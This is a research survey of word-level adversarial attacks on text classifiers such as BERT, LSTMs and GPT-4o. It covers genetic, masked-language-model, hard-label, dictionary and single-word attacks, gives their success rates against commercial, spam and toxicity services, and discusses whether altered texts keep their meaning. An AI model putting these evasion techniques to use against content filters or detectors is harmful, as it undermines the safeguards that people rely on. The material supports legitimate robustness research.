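TextFooler and PWWS are greedy, meaning they don't revisit a word once they have replaced it, even if a different choice would have worked better with later changes. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues avoided this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered versions of a text and combines the better ones.

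In the basic step, the program changes one word. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors, and finds its eight closest neighbours within a set distance. A language model then keeps the four that fit best between the surrounding words. The program uses whichever of these most raises the probability of the attacker's target label.

The attack applies this step 60 times to the original text to create a first generation of 60 versions. If the model mislabels the best version, the attack ends. Otherwise, that version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack fills the other 59 places with "children". It picks two parents for each child, with versions closer to success more likely to be picked, and takes the word in each position from one parent or the other at random. It then changes one more word in the child. This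 continues for at most 20 generations.

In the four-word review, one parent might be "splendid moving funny slow", with a total of 1.5, and the other "brilliant touching funny slow", with a total of 2.5. Neither fools the model. A child has a one in four chance of inheriting both "splendid" and "touching", which brings the total to 0 and flips the label.

On IMDB reviews, the genetic attack fooled an LSTM 97% of the time, compared with 52% for repeating the basic step on a single text. It also changed fewer words, 14.7% instead of 19%. This is good evidence for combining versions, though the simpler method was a weak baseline because it chose its words at random. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler, which is greedy but ranks the words first, succeeded on 99.7% of reviews against an LSTM and changed 5.1% of the words. The comparison isn't exact because the two attacks draw on different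 numbers of candidates, but it suggests that ranking the words can make up for a simpler search.

Keeping a population also takes many queries and a lot of time. In the comparison by Li, Ma and colleagues, the genetic attack made 6,493 queries per IMDB review against BERT and took about 43 minutes, while TextFooler took 42 seconds. Alzantot and colleagues had measured an average of 43.5 seconds for their successful attacks, but they attacked an LSTM and cut the reviews to 100 words.

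### Words that fit the context

A fixed list of neighbours gives a word the same candidates in every sentence, whatever the word means there. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a man "shows the ransom money to the other", and TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify". The two words are related when evidence shows something, but not when a man shows money. In another sentence, TextFooler replaced "biking" with "motorcycle". Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, point out that a synonym list might replace "poor" with "broke" in a complaint about poor service.

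BAE finds replacements with a masked language model, a network trained to guess hidden words from the words around them. BERT is a masked language model before it is fine-tuned for a task, so the original BERT can supply words for an attack on a fine-tuned copy. BAE ranks the input's words by the effect of deleting each one, replaces the top-ranked word with a mask token, and takes BERT's 50 most likely words for that position. These suggestions usually fit the grammar but don't have to keep the meaning, so BERT may well suggest "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good".

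BAE therefore discards replacement words whose part of speech differs from the original word's, and texts whose similarity to the original text is below 0.8, again according to the Universal Sentence Encoder. Like TextFooler, it then picks the most similar text that flips the label or, if none does, the text that lowers the model's confidence most.

BAE can also insert words, by placing the mask next to an existing word instead of over it. In one example, adding "lovely", "platform" and "pleasant" to "This film offers many delights and surprises" changed BERT's label from positive to negative. Insertion leaves every original word in place, which helps keep the similarity score high, but the new words can change the text's meaning.

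BERT-Attack, the method of Li, Ma and colleagues, leaves the original word in the input when it generates replacements. Their example is "I like the cat". If "cat" is masked, "dog" fits just as well, because nothing in the remaining text shows which animal the writer meant. Keeping "cat" in the input tends to produce candidates closer to it in meaning. It also saves computation, because a single pass over the unaltered text gives candidates for every position, while BAE has to run the language model again for each word it masks.

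BERT splits rare words into pieces. To replace such a word, BERT-Attack combines the suggestions for its pieces and keeps the combinations to which the language model assigns the highest probability. When the attack skipped these words, BERT's accuracy under attack on Yelp reviews rose from 5.1% to 7.1%.

Since BERT doesn't reliably distinguish synonyms from antonyms, the attack also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms when the task is sentiment analysis. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that antonyms and unrelated words can still get through. Some of their successful replacements barely change the meaning, such as "plot" for "story" in a negative review. Others are odd, such as "inordinately recommend" for "highly recommend".

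With these candidates, BERT-Attack made 454 queries per IMDB review and changed 4.4% of the words, while TextFooler made 1,134 queries and changed 6.1%. When BAE could only replace words, Garg and Ramakrishnan found it weaker than TextFooler against BERT on most of their datasets, but usually stronger against an LSTM or a CNN. They suggest that BERT may be hard to fool with BERT's own suggestions, because the target and the attacker started as the same network. BERT-Attack is evidence against this explanation, since it also uses BERT to attack BERT and does better than TextFooler. BAE may instead have too few good candidates, because it hides the original word and then filters strictly.

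### When the attacker sees only the label

The attacks above use confidence scores to tell whether a replacement has helped. Hard-label attacks don't have these scores, so they first replace many words with random synonyms until the label flips. This produces a text that the model misclassifies but that has far more changes than necessary. The attacks then undo or soften the changes, checking after each step that the label is still wrong.

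Suppose the random start turns the four-word review into "splendid touching comical sluggish", where "sluggish" weighs −1.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.8 − 1.5 − 2 = −0.7, so the label is "negative". Restoring "slow" raises the total to −0.2, and restoring "funny" as well raises it to 0, but the label stays "negative" both times. Restoring "moving" or "brilliant" next would make the total positive, so the attacker keeps those two replacements. The result is "splendid touching funny slow", which the attacker found using only the model's labels, not its probabilities.

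*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a repeated cycle. The attack tries putting back each original word on its own and sets aside those that would restore the correct label. It sorts the rest by how similar each would make the text to the original, then puts them back in that order as long as the model's label stays wrong.

The attack next tries to swap each remaining replacement for one more similar to the original word. Testing every synonym would use too many queries, so it samples a few and picks one that keeps the label wrong, which serves as an anchor. It then considers only synonyms that are closer to the anchor than to the original word. It tests these in order of their similarity to the original word and takes the first that keeps the label wrong. Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on text classifiers sold by Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, where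 it changed 7.7% and 6.1% of the words.

Guo and colleagues object that such methods are still greedy, because they settle one position at a time and gradually rule out combinations they have never tried. Their July 2026 attack, LBA, keeps revisiting positions. It begins with the usual random start and restores some of the original words. In each round, it picks one of the positions changed at the start, puts a random synonym there, and decides whether to query the model with the new text.

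The decision follows Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. The attack calculates an acceptance rate,

α = min(1, [π(new) · g(current | new)] / [π(current) · g(new | current)]),

and accepts the new text if α exceeds a random number. The function g is a correction based on how similar the two texts are to the original. The function π estimates how promising a text is, and it is the product of two parts. One part is higher for positions where changes have often produced a wrong label before. The other measures quality: half of its weight goes to changing fewer words, a quarter to similarity, and the rest to grammar and fluency.

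LBA calculates all this without the target model, so it uses no queries on texts it rejects. It sends each accepted text to the model. If the model's answer is still wrong, LBA updates its record of useful positions and tries to restore more original words. Because of the random number, it sometimes accepts a less promising text, which lets it move away from a combination where a greedy search would get stuck.

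The table gives results against BERT under the smallest query limits that Guo and colleagues tested. All the hard-label attacks used the same random start, so they have the same success rate and differ only in how well they clean up the text afterwards.

| | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query limit | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Success, all hard-label attacks | 90.7% | 78.0% | 97.1% | 87.3% |
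| Success, TextFooler | 13.7% | 16.1% | 32.2% | 40.3% |
| Words changed, LBA | 14.0% | 14.3% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Words changed, best earlier hard-label attack | 21.6% | 25.4% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

TextFooler succeeds less often, despite having more information, because it uses one query per word to rank the words before it changes any. On an average IMDB review, this takes up about half of the query limit. A random start skips the ranking but heavily alters the text. When TextFooler did succeed within the limit on IMDB, it changed only 3.1% of the words, though these were presumably the easier reviews.

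LBA improves on earlier hard-label attacks most on long reviews, where there are more combinations to search. It also changed the fewest words of the attacks tested against large language models, though it usually needed more changes against these models than against BERT. Against GPT-4o (2024), it changed 19.8% of the words in MR reviews and 22.3% in Yelp reviews.

### Swaps prepared in advance

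An attacker can also do most of the searching before choosing a text. The same words occur in many reviews, so a replacement that worked against the model once may work again. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built an attack that uses a dictionary of such swaps. They mainly aimed to use few queries, which makes an attack harder to notice.

The dictionary was built from the 200 most frequent words in IMDB reviews, excluding stop words and names, and 100 reviews containing each word. A modified TextFooler attacked these reviews many times, and the swaps that helped to flip a label were recorded. Each swap's score combines its effect on the model's confidence, its weight in a LIME explanation and how often it has flipped labels before. Another term is meant to lower the score of swaps that change the meaning.

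Enhos and colleagues keep separate lists for positive and negative reviews because a useful swap rarely works in reverse. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can turn a positive label negative, but the reverse swap in a negative review may not turn its label positive. They attribute this partly to the rarity of some of the words. The weights in the four-word review can't reproduce this asymmetry, because in a purely additive model the reverse swap always has exactly the opposite effect on the total.

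The attack first queries the model once to get the label, which determines which list of swaps to use. It then applies up to 30 of the highest-scoring swaps that fit the text, stopping when the label flips, and undoes any it didn't need. Against BERT on IMDB, it averaged 27.5 queries and succeeded on 99.7% of reviews. The closest competing attack, E2A, needed 39.3 queries. E2A also learns in advance which words matter, but it doesn't rank their replacements.

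The figure of 27.5 queries excludes those used to build the dictionary. If the attacker builds it by attacking the target itself, most of the queries are still sent to the target, only earlier, and the owner could notice them then. A fairer test uses a dictionary built on a similar model that the attacker controls, which did almost as well, with 30.0 queries and 99.3% success. Both results are for a version of BERT fine-tuned on only 1,000 film reviews, which may have been easier to fool than a fully trained classifier.

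Query counts are most useful for comparing attacks within one study, because comparing them between studies is risky. On IMDB reviews, TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries according to Jin and colleagues, 733 according to Guo and colleagues and 107 according to Enhos and colleagues. The last figure is hard to reconcile with a ranking that takes one query per word, unless the texts were short or the attack ranked the words in some other way. Which attack needs fewer queries can also differ between studies. Li, Ma and colleagues found that BERT-Attack needed fewer than half as many queries as TextFooler, but Enhos and colleagues found that it needed seven times as many.

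### Changing a single word

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) did more preparation before attacking, after noticing that existing attacks often succeeded with one replacement. About half of TextFooler's successes against BERT on MR changed only one word, as did 17% on AG News. The same words also kept appearing. For example, adding "online" to business stories repeatedly made a classifier label them as technology news.

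They measured this with a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The flip capability of word w is

κ(w) = (number of texts that w can flip) / (number of texts the model gets right).

A word can flip a text if substituting it for some single word in the text changes the model's label, even if the meaning changes too. Calculating κ, the share of texts a word can flip, exactly for BERT took 197 hours on a GPU for AG News and 115 for MR. On MR, 95% of vocabulary words could each flip at least 12.4% of the texts, and the top 0.1% could each flip at least 49.4%.

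A faster method masks each position in turn and uses gradients to estimate how much each possible word there would lower the probability of the right label. It then tests the most promising words first and stops after a long run of failures. The search misses some flips, so it gives a lower bound on κ.

SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries each one in each position of the text, which gives 50 × L possible versions for a text of L words. It samples from these versions until it has found 50 that fool the model or has tried them all. From the versions that fool the model, it picks the best by similarity to the original and fluency. Xu and colleagues count the result as a success only if its similarity is above 0.8. By that standard, the attack succeeded against BERT on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR texts. Both rates are higher than TextFooler's, even when TextFooler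 could change any number of words.

SP-Attack starts with words that tend to change the model's prediction, then looks for a place where substituting one does little harm to the meaning. TextFooler works in the opposite order, starting with near-synonyms and testing whether any of them changes the prediction. In the four-word review, no near-synonym is likely to flip the label alone, because the replacement for "brilliant" would need a weight of −1 or less. But suppose "television" weighs −1.5 because the training reviews mostly used it when complaining that a film looked cheaply made. Then "television moving funny slow" has a total of −0.5 and is classified as "negative", though a reader would probably still find it favourable, if a little puzzling.

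The preparation requires gradients, so an outsider with only query access couldn't carry it out in this form. Xu and colleagues instead suggest an insider attack, in which someone with access to the classifier calculates the scores and leaks the list. Anyone who receives the list can then use its few dozen words without access to the model's internals.

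## How often do the attacks succeed, and on which tasks?

Some papers on word-level attacks report the attack success rate, while others report the model's accuracy before and after the attack. A reader can calculate the success rate from the two accuracies. On MR, the set of short film reviews, TextFooler lowers BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. For every 1,000 reviews, BERT goes from 860 right answers to 115, so the attack flips 745 of the 860. The attack success rate is therefore

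(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before = (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 74.5 / 86.0 ≈ 87%.

BERT's error rate after the attack is slightly higher, at 88.5%, because it includes the 140 reviews that BERT got wrong before the attack. The gap is wider for a weaker model. If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, its error rate is 70%, but the attack has succeeded on only half of the texts the model originally classified correctly.

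### TextFooler on seven datasets

Jin and colleagues report the fullest set of results for one attack. They ran TextFooler on BERT with 1,000 test texts from each dataset, and the success rates below are calculated from the accuracies they reported. Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and the fake news dataset contains whole articles labelled real or fake. For the two entailment datasets, SNLI and MNLI, the attack changed only the hypothesis.

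| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 96% | 18.5% | 60 |
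| MNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 89% | 15.2% | 78 |

TextFooler succeeds at least 80% of the time on every dataset, so the tasks differ more in how much text it has to change. It changes 16.7% of the words in MR film reviews and 6.1% in IMDB film reviews. Because IMDB reviews are longer, this comes to roughly 3 words in an average MR review and 13 in an average IMDB review. A long review gives the attacker more words to choose from, and only some of them have much effect on the label. Li, Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with BERT-Attack, and suggest that the model's label for a long review depends on only a few of its words.

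Yelp reviews are shorter than IMDB reviews but still need about 21 changes, so length can't be the whole explanation. BERT is more accurate on Yelp, and Jin and colleagues observe that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. This observation fits the number of changes but not the success rate, which is higher on Yelp than on IMDB.

Attacks on news topic classification change the largest share of words, 22.0%, or nine or ten words in an average AG News text. This is a little surprising, since the attacker can aim for any of three wrong labels instead of one. A likely reason is that the evidence for a topic is spread over many words. In a report on a football match, the teams, the score and the stadium all indicate sport, and replacing one with a near-synonym leaves the others in place.

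In entailment, 18.5% of an eight-word hypothesis is only one or two words. Changing those words often changes the model's answer, and accuracy on SNLI falls almost to zero. Sometimes the correct answer changes too. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a running kid and the hypothesis "a kid is running". If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis, the hypothesis no longer follows from the premise, so a model that changes its answer is correct. Some of the 96% must be cases like this.

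The attack succeeds least often on fake news detection. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier call a real article fake and much harder to make it call a fake one real, though they don't give separate figures. They say only that this matches intuition. One possible reason is that awkward synonyms make a professionally edited article look less professional, but can't make a badly written one look better. The attack also takes many queries and edits, at 4,403 queries and about 100 changed words per article.

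### Other attacks and other models

BERT-Attack, which gets its replacements from a masked language model, did better than TextFooler on most of the same tasks:

| Dataset | Accuracy after BERT-Attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| Yelp | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| AG News | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Fake news | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
| SNLI | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |
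| MNLI | 7.9% | 8.8% | 19 |

BERT-Attack leaves BERT with lower accuracy than TextFooler does on every task except SNLI, and it always changes fewer words. The largest difference is on fake news, where it changes about ten words per article instead of a hundred. Topic classification again needs the most changes, so that result doesn't depend on TextFooler's list of synonyms.

Li, Ma and colleagues also attacked the premise instead of the hypothesis. Premises are longer, averaging 18 words in SNLI, and were harder to attack. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 20.8% after changing a third of the premise, compared with 4.0% when it changed the hypothesis. BERT-Attack reduced it to 16.1% by changing the premise. A success rate for entailment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sentence the attack changed.

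Older networks were easier to fool than BERT on all five classification datasets. TextFooler reduced a CNN's accuracy on IMDB from 89.2% to zero by changing 3.5% of the words. BERT had no such advantage on entailment. Its accuracy on SNLI fell to 4.0%, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% for two older models.

Making BERT larger gave little protection against attacks. On IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack succeeded 87% of the time against both the standard version and BERT-large, even though BERT-large was more accurate before the attack (98.2% compared with 90.9%). On MNLI, it succeeded 85% of the time against BERT-large and 91% against the standard version.

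PWWS, which orders words partly by how much their best synonym helps the attack, succeeded on about 94% of IMDB reviews against a CNN, based on the accuracies Ren and colleagues report. When Enhos and colleagues ran it on a version of BERT, it succeeded on 97.4%.

Spam filters seem to be harder to fool when the attacker can change only a few words. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used the same word-replacement method to attack a CNN on three tasks. When the attack could change 5% of the words, it succeeded on 39.7% of news articles in a fake news dataset, 20.7% of Yelp reviews and 12.9% of e-mails. At 20%, the rates were 45.4%, 55.9% and 45.3%. The higher limit thus raised the success rate only slightly on fake news but more than tripled it on e-mails.

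Lei and colleagues then let the attack paraphrase whole sentences too. The CNN's accuracy on e-mails fell from 99.1% to 48.6%, which was still higher than its accuracy under attack on Yelp (23.1%) or news (35.4%), even though the attack had more freedom on e-mails. It could paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences instead of 20%, and it had no fluency limit, because the e-mails contained too many corrupted words for the language model to measure fluency. The printed example turns a genuine message about a programming language into "spam", whereas a spammer would want the opposite.

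Each of these tasks outputs a single label, so successful attacks are easy to count. A translation can be partly wrong, so an attacker on a translation system must first decide how much worse the output has to get. In reading comprehension, changing the paragraph can also change the correct answer. Lei and colleagues note that Jia and Liang's well-known 2017 attack on reading comprehension inserted sentences instead of replacing words. They treat it as a separate problem because the additions change what the text says. Success rates from such attacks aren't comparable with the ones above.

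### Commercial services

A company's text classifier is a more realistic target than a model the researchers trained themselves. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) attacked ten sentiment analysis services and models using only the confidence scores they returned. For each important word, it tried a word close in meaning and four kinds of misspelling, such as "fo0lish" for "foolish", and kept whichever lowered the confidence most. These were the results for the four largest providers:

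| Service | Accuracy before, IMDB | Success, IMDB | Words changed, IMDB | Success, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 86.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 98.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 96.8% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 95.7% |

On the models that Li, Ji and colleagues trained themselves, altering a random 10% of the words succeeded at most 2.7% of the time. The attacks succeed more often because they choose which words to alter, not simply because they introduce errors.

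But much of the success came from misspellings, and whole-word replacement was among the least used changes. When the researchers ran the altered IMDB reviews through a spelling checker, the success rates against these four services fell to between 20.8% and 32.2%. An attack that only substituted whole words might have exceeded those rates, since this one used a misspelling whenever it worked better than a synonym.

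Detectors of toxic comments were harder to fool. The attack succeeded against Google's Perspective on 60.1% of texts, and against four other detectors on 58.2% to 82.1%. To fool one of those four, Aylien's, the attack had to change 32% of the words. Toxic comments often contain an insult or obscenity that is enough to make them toxic, and an attacker can disguise such a word with a typo more easily than replace it with a harmless synonym.

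The figures are for the services as they were in 2019. Li, Ji and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which said they would fix them in the next version.

### Success with few queries

The newest work on classifiers focuses on reducing the number of queries. The dictionary attack by Enhos and colleagues reached its 99.70% success rate on IMDB reviews, with an average of 27.49 queries, after trial runs on 2,000 other reviews were used to adjust the scores of its prepared swaps. Without those trial runs, its success rate was 98.5% with an average of 29.1 queries, so most of the reduction in queries came from the dictionary itself.

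They also ran eight earlier attacks on the same version of BERT. PWWS averaged 1,439 queries per review, while BERT-Attack averaged 787 and succeeded 99.6% of the time. An attack that searches with a swarm of candidate texts succeeded every time but used 104,624 queries per review. That is about 3,800 times as many as the dictionary attack used, and it succeeded on only three more reviews per thousand.

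Guo and colleagues instead fixed the number of queries in advance. They attacked BERT under three query limits, and their hard-label attack, LBA, did far better than TextFooler at the smallest. Each row gives the results for the three limits in order.

| Dataset | Query limits | Success, TextFooler | Success, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50, 100, 150 | 13.7%, 51.9%, 73.2% | 90.7%, 93.6%, 94.6% |
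| AG News | 100, 200, 300 | 16.1%, 36.2%, 55.9% | 78.0%, 86.0%, 87.7% |
| Yelp | 200, 400, 600 | 32.2%, 63.0%, 80.1% | 97.1%, 99.4%, 99.6% |
| IMDB | 400, 700, 1,000 | 40.3%, 66.0%, 75.0% | 87.3%, 88.8%, 93.3% |

LBA gains much less than TextFooler from the extra queries, because the random start it shares with other hard-label attacks has already flipped most of the labels. AG News is again the most resistant dataset for both attacks at every query limit, except for TextFooler at the lowest limit.

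### Do altered texts fool other models?

An attacker who can't query the target many times might prepare the text on another model and hope that the target makes the same mistake. This works only to the extent that both models give too little weight to the same words. For example, the altered four-word review "splendid touching funny slow" has a total of 0 on the first classifier. If a second classifier has the same weights except that "splendid" weighs 2 instead of 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the answer is still "positive".

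Jin and colleagues collected texts that fooled one model and gave them to two others. The table shows how often those two models answered correctly.

| Dataset | Texts made to fool | Accuracy of the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | LSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | CNN 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | CNN 84.1%, LSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
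| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

When models are tested on texts altered to fool a different model, their accuracy stays between 74.9% and 90.2% on IMDB, and between 49.4% and 67.7% on SNLI. BERT gets 90.9% of unaltered IMDB reviews right, so the texts made for the CNN hardly affected it. On SNLI its usual accuracy is 89.4%, and the texts made for ESIM, an older entailment model, reduced it by about 30 points. Evidently, either entailment models share more weaknesses, or the altered hypotheses more often have a different right answer, which would lower every model's measured accuracy.

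Only one of the four possible comparisons in Jin and colleagues' table supports their conclusion that texts made to fool BERT transfer best. Each comparison tests two sets of altered texts on the same model, and the texts made for BERT did more damage only against ESIM.

BERT-Attack found a similar difference between the tasks. Other models kept 71% to 87% accuracy on its altered IMDB texts but only 43% to 60% on its altered MNLI texts. The lowest MNLI figures, 43% and 45%, were for transfer between standard BERT and BERT-large, which suggests that closely related models are more likely to make the same mistakes.

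Transfer to commercial services was modest as well. On the IMDB task, reviews that Li, Ji and colleagues altered to fool their own models also fooled five outside services and models 14.5% to 31.4% of the time. The highest transfer rate in their study was 54.3%, against a toxicity detector. An attacker with many texts to submit could accept such rates, since each text needs at most one query.

A prepared list of word swaps transfers to another model much better than a finished adversarial text, because the attacker can still query the target and keep trying. Enhos and colleagues built their dictionary of swaps on BERT, then used it to attack two other models. The attack succeeded on about 97% of reviews against a CNN and 96% against an older recurrent network. After 2,000 practice attacks on other reviews, these rates rose to 98% and 99%.

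### Why published rates can't be ranked

An attack's measured success rate can rise without any improvement in its method. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler succeeds on 85% of IMDB reviews against BERT, while Enhos and colleagues report 99.0% for the same attack, dataset and type of model. One reason is probably that Enhos and colleagues lowered the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.7 to 0.5, which allows more replacements, including worse ones. The share of changed words rose from 6.1% to 14.1%. They also fine-tuned their BERT on only 1,000 reviews.

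The choice of replacement words can affect an attack's success as much as the search method does. Lei and colleagues rebuilt an earlier greedy attack with their own word list. The original attack had reduced an LSTM's accuracy on fake news to 37.0%, and the rebuilt version reduced it to 22.8%. On Yelp, the rebuilt attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 29.2% instead of 24.0%. Lei and colleagues say that results from different replacement sets are not directly comparable.

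Query limits have an even larger effect. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, TextFooler's success rate on MR rose from 13.7% with a limit of 50 queries to 73.2% with a limit of 150. A low limit can also make the share of words an attack changes misleadingly small. On IMDB, TextFooler changed 3.1% of words with a limit of 400 queries and 5.4% with a limit of 1,000.

Success also depends on the target model. The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues fooled an LSTM on 97% of IMDB reviews, but its success rate against BERT was about 50% in the tests by Li, Ma and colleagues, which left BERT with 45.7% accuracy. Those tests used only 50 reviews, so chance alone could move the rate by about 14 points in either direction, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 reviews.

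Small differences between the highest success rates mean very little, even within one study. Enhos and colleagues tested 1,000 reviews, so the gap between their 99.70% and BERT-Attack's 99.58% is about one review. These rates also don't measure how many of the altered texts a reader would accept, and they fall considerably under stricter checks of meaning.

The most reliable comparisons change only the attack and keep the target, the replacement words and the limits fixed, but even then the ranking of attacks may not hold on other data. *WADBERT* (2026) tested its detector of malicious web requests against five attacks, and TextFooler had the lowest success rate. TextFooler chooses replacements that are close to the original word in a space of English word vectors, which is probably a poor way to change a web address. It also needed more queries than two of the other attacks, BAE and CLARE,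 on one set of requests, and fewer than both on another.

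## Do the altered texts still mean the same thing?

An attack's success rate is how often it changed the model's label, but the model has made a mistake only if the correct label stayed the same. The number of real errors among the reported successes therefore depends on how people interpret the altered texts.

### Conditions for a fair test

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) classifies the constraints that attackers place on altered texts, using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as an example. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning. Changing "compare" to "compares" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" also keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has tampered with the line. A fair altered text should therefore keep its meaning, stay grammatical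 and not look odd. For a classifier, people must also still give the text the same label.

An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, which should change its answer when "wherefore" replaces "why", although the two words mean the same. Changing "good" to "tolerable" in a film review is a small edit, but "tolerable" is weaker praise, so the correct label may change too. An attack can also change the meaning without changing the sentiment, for example by replacing "dog" with "cat" in a favourable film review. Researchers who ask readers about meaning can therefore reach a different conclusion from those who ask them for a label.

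### What the attacks' developers found

Early reports suggested that the altered texts kept their meaning. Alzantot and colleagues wrote that people still classified their altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Jin and colleagues tested 100 altered MR reviews that fooled an LSTM and 100 altered SNLI hypotheses that fooled BERT. Two native English speakers completed each rating task. They judged labels and grammar on a shuffled mix of original and altered texts.

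| | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grammar of the originals (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |

If these figures are right, most of TextFooler's successes are real errors, though the share is smaller for entailment than for reviews. Jin and colleagues also acknowledged that the attack can use a word in the wrong sense ("testify" for "shows"), break the grammar, or change the right answer in entailment ("girl" for "kid").

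### A different question gets a different answer

Morris and colleagues repeated the check with ten crowd workers per text and 100 successful texts for each combination of attack and dataset. The workers saw the changes highlighted and rated whether they preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4. Rescaled from 0 to 1, TextFooler's average is 0.57, far below the 0.91 and 0.86 that Jin and colleagues reported.

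Morris and colleagues think the wording of the question matters. Jin and colleagues asked whether the two texts were similar, and people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. One attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which still shares several words with the original. Highlighting the changes may also have made the workers stricter by drawing their attention to the words that differed.

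The altered texts often looked odd as well. For half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original. Workers shown one MR review at a time guessed that a computer had altered 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals.

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a much harsher verdict. They showed workers 100 individual replacements from each of four attacks, with a few surrounding words, and asked whether each one preserved the meaning. On average, workers at least "somewhat agreed" for 24% of TextFooler's replacements, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

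An altered text usually contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if all of them were acceptable. They estimated the share of valid texts as

P(valid) = Σ p(i) · v^i,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words and v is the share of acceptable replacements. With v = 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has about 6%, and a text with three has about 1%. Over all successful attacks, the estimate is around 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. This is the basis for their statement that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

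The formula assumes that replacements are independent. If good replacements cluster in certain texts, more than 4% of texts could be valid. In the extreme case, where every text has either only good replacements or only bad ones, the figure would be 24%. Hauser and colleagues expect the true figure to be below 4%, because readers may reject a sentence with several changes even if each change is acceptable alone.

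The estimate also concerns meaning, not the label. A reader might object that replacing "brilliant" with "splendid" weakens the four-word review, yet still call "splendid touching funny slow" favourable.

### Do readers still give the same label?

In the largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Some were originals, and others had been altered by nine attacks to fool a smaller relative of BERT. Participants first saw each text without its other version, and they correctly labeled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts.

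Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But people also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28%. The 28% is also an average, and results differ widely between attacks. CLARE, like BAE and BERT-Attack, gets its replacements from a masked language model.

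| Texts | Correctly labelled by readers | Suspected of being altered | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

Readers labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. But they gave the attack a middling score for preserving meaning and found most of its texts suspicious. These results largely reconcile the earlier studies. A TextFooler review is often clumsy and no longer says quite the same thing, but a reader can usually still tell whether the writer liked the film. The definition of an adversarial example depends on the reader's answer, so most of TextFooler's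 successes on short reviews meet it.

The study has limits. Participants saw an even spread of lightly and heavily altered texts, not the mix that each attack naturally produces. Heavier changes made participants more suspicious but didn't affect how accurately they labelled the texts. The study also covered only sentiment, where a text can change a good deal and still keep its label.

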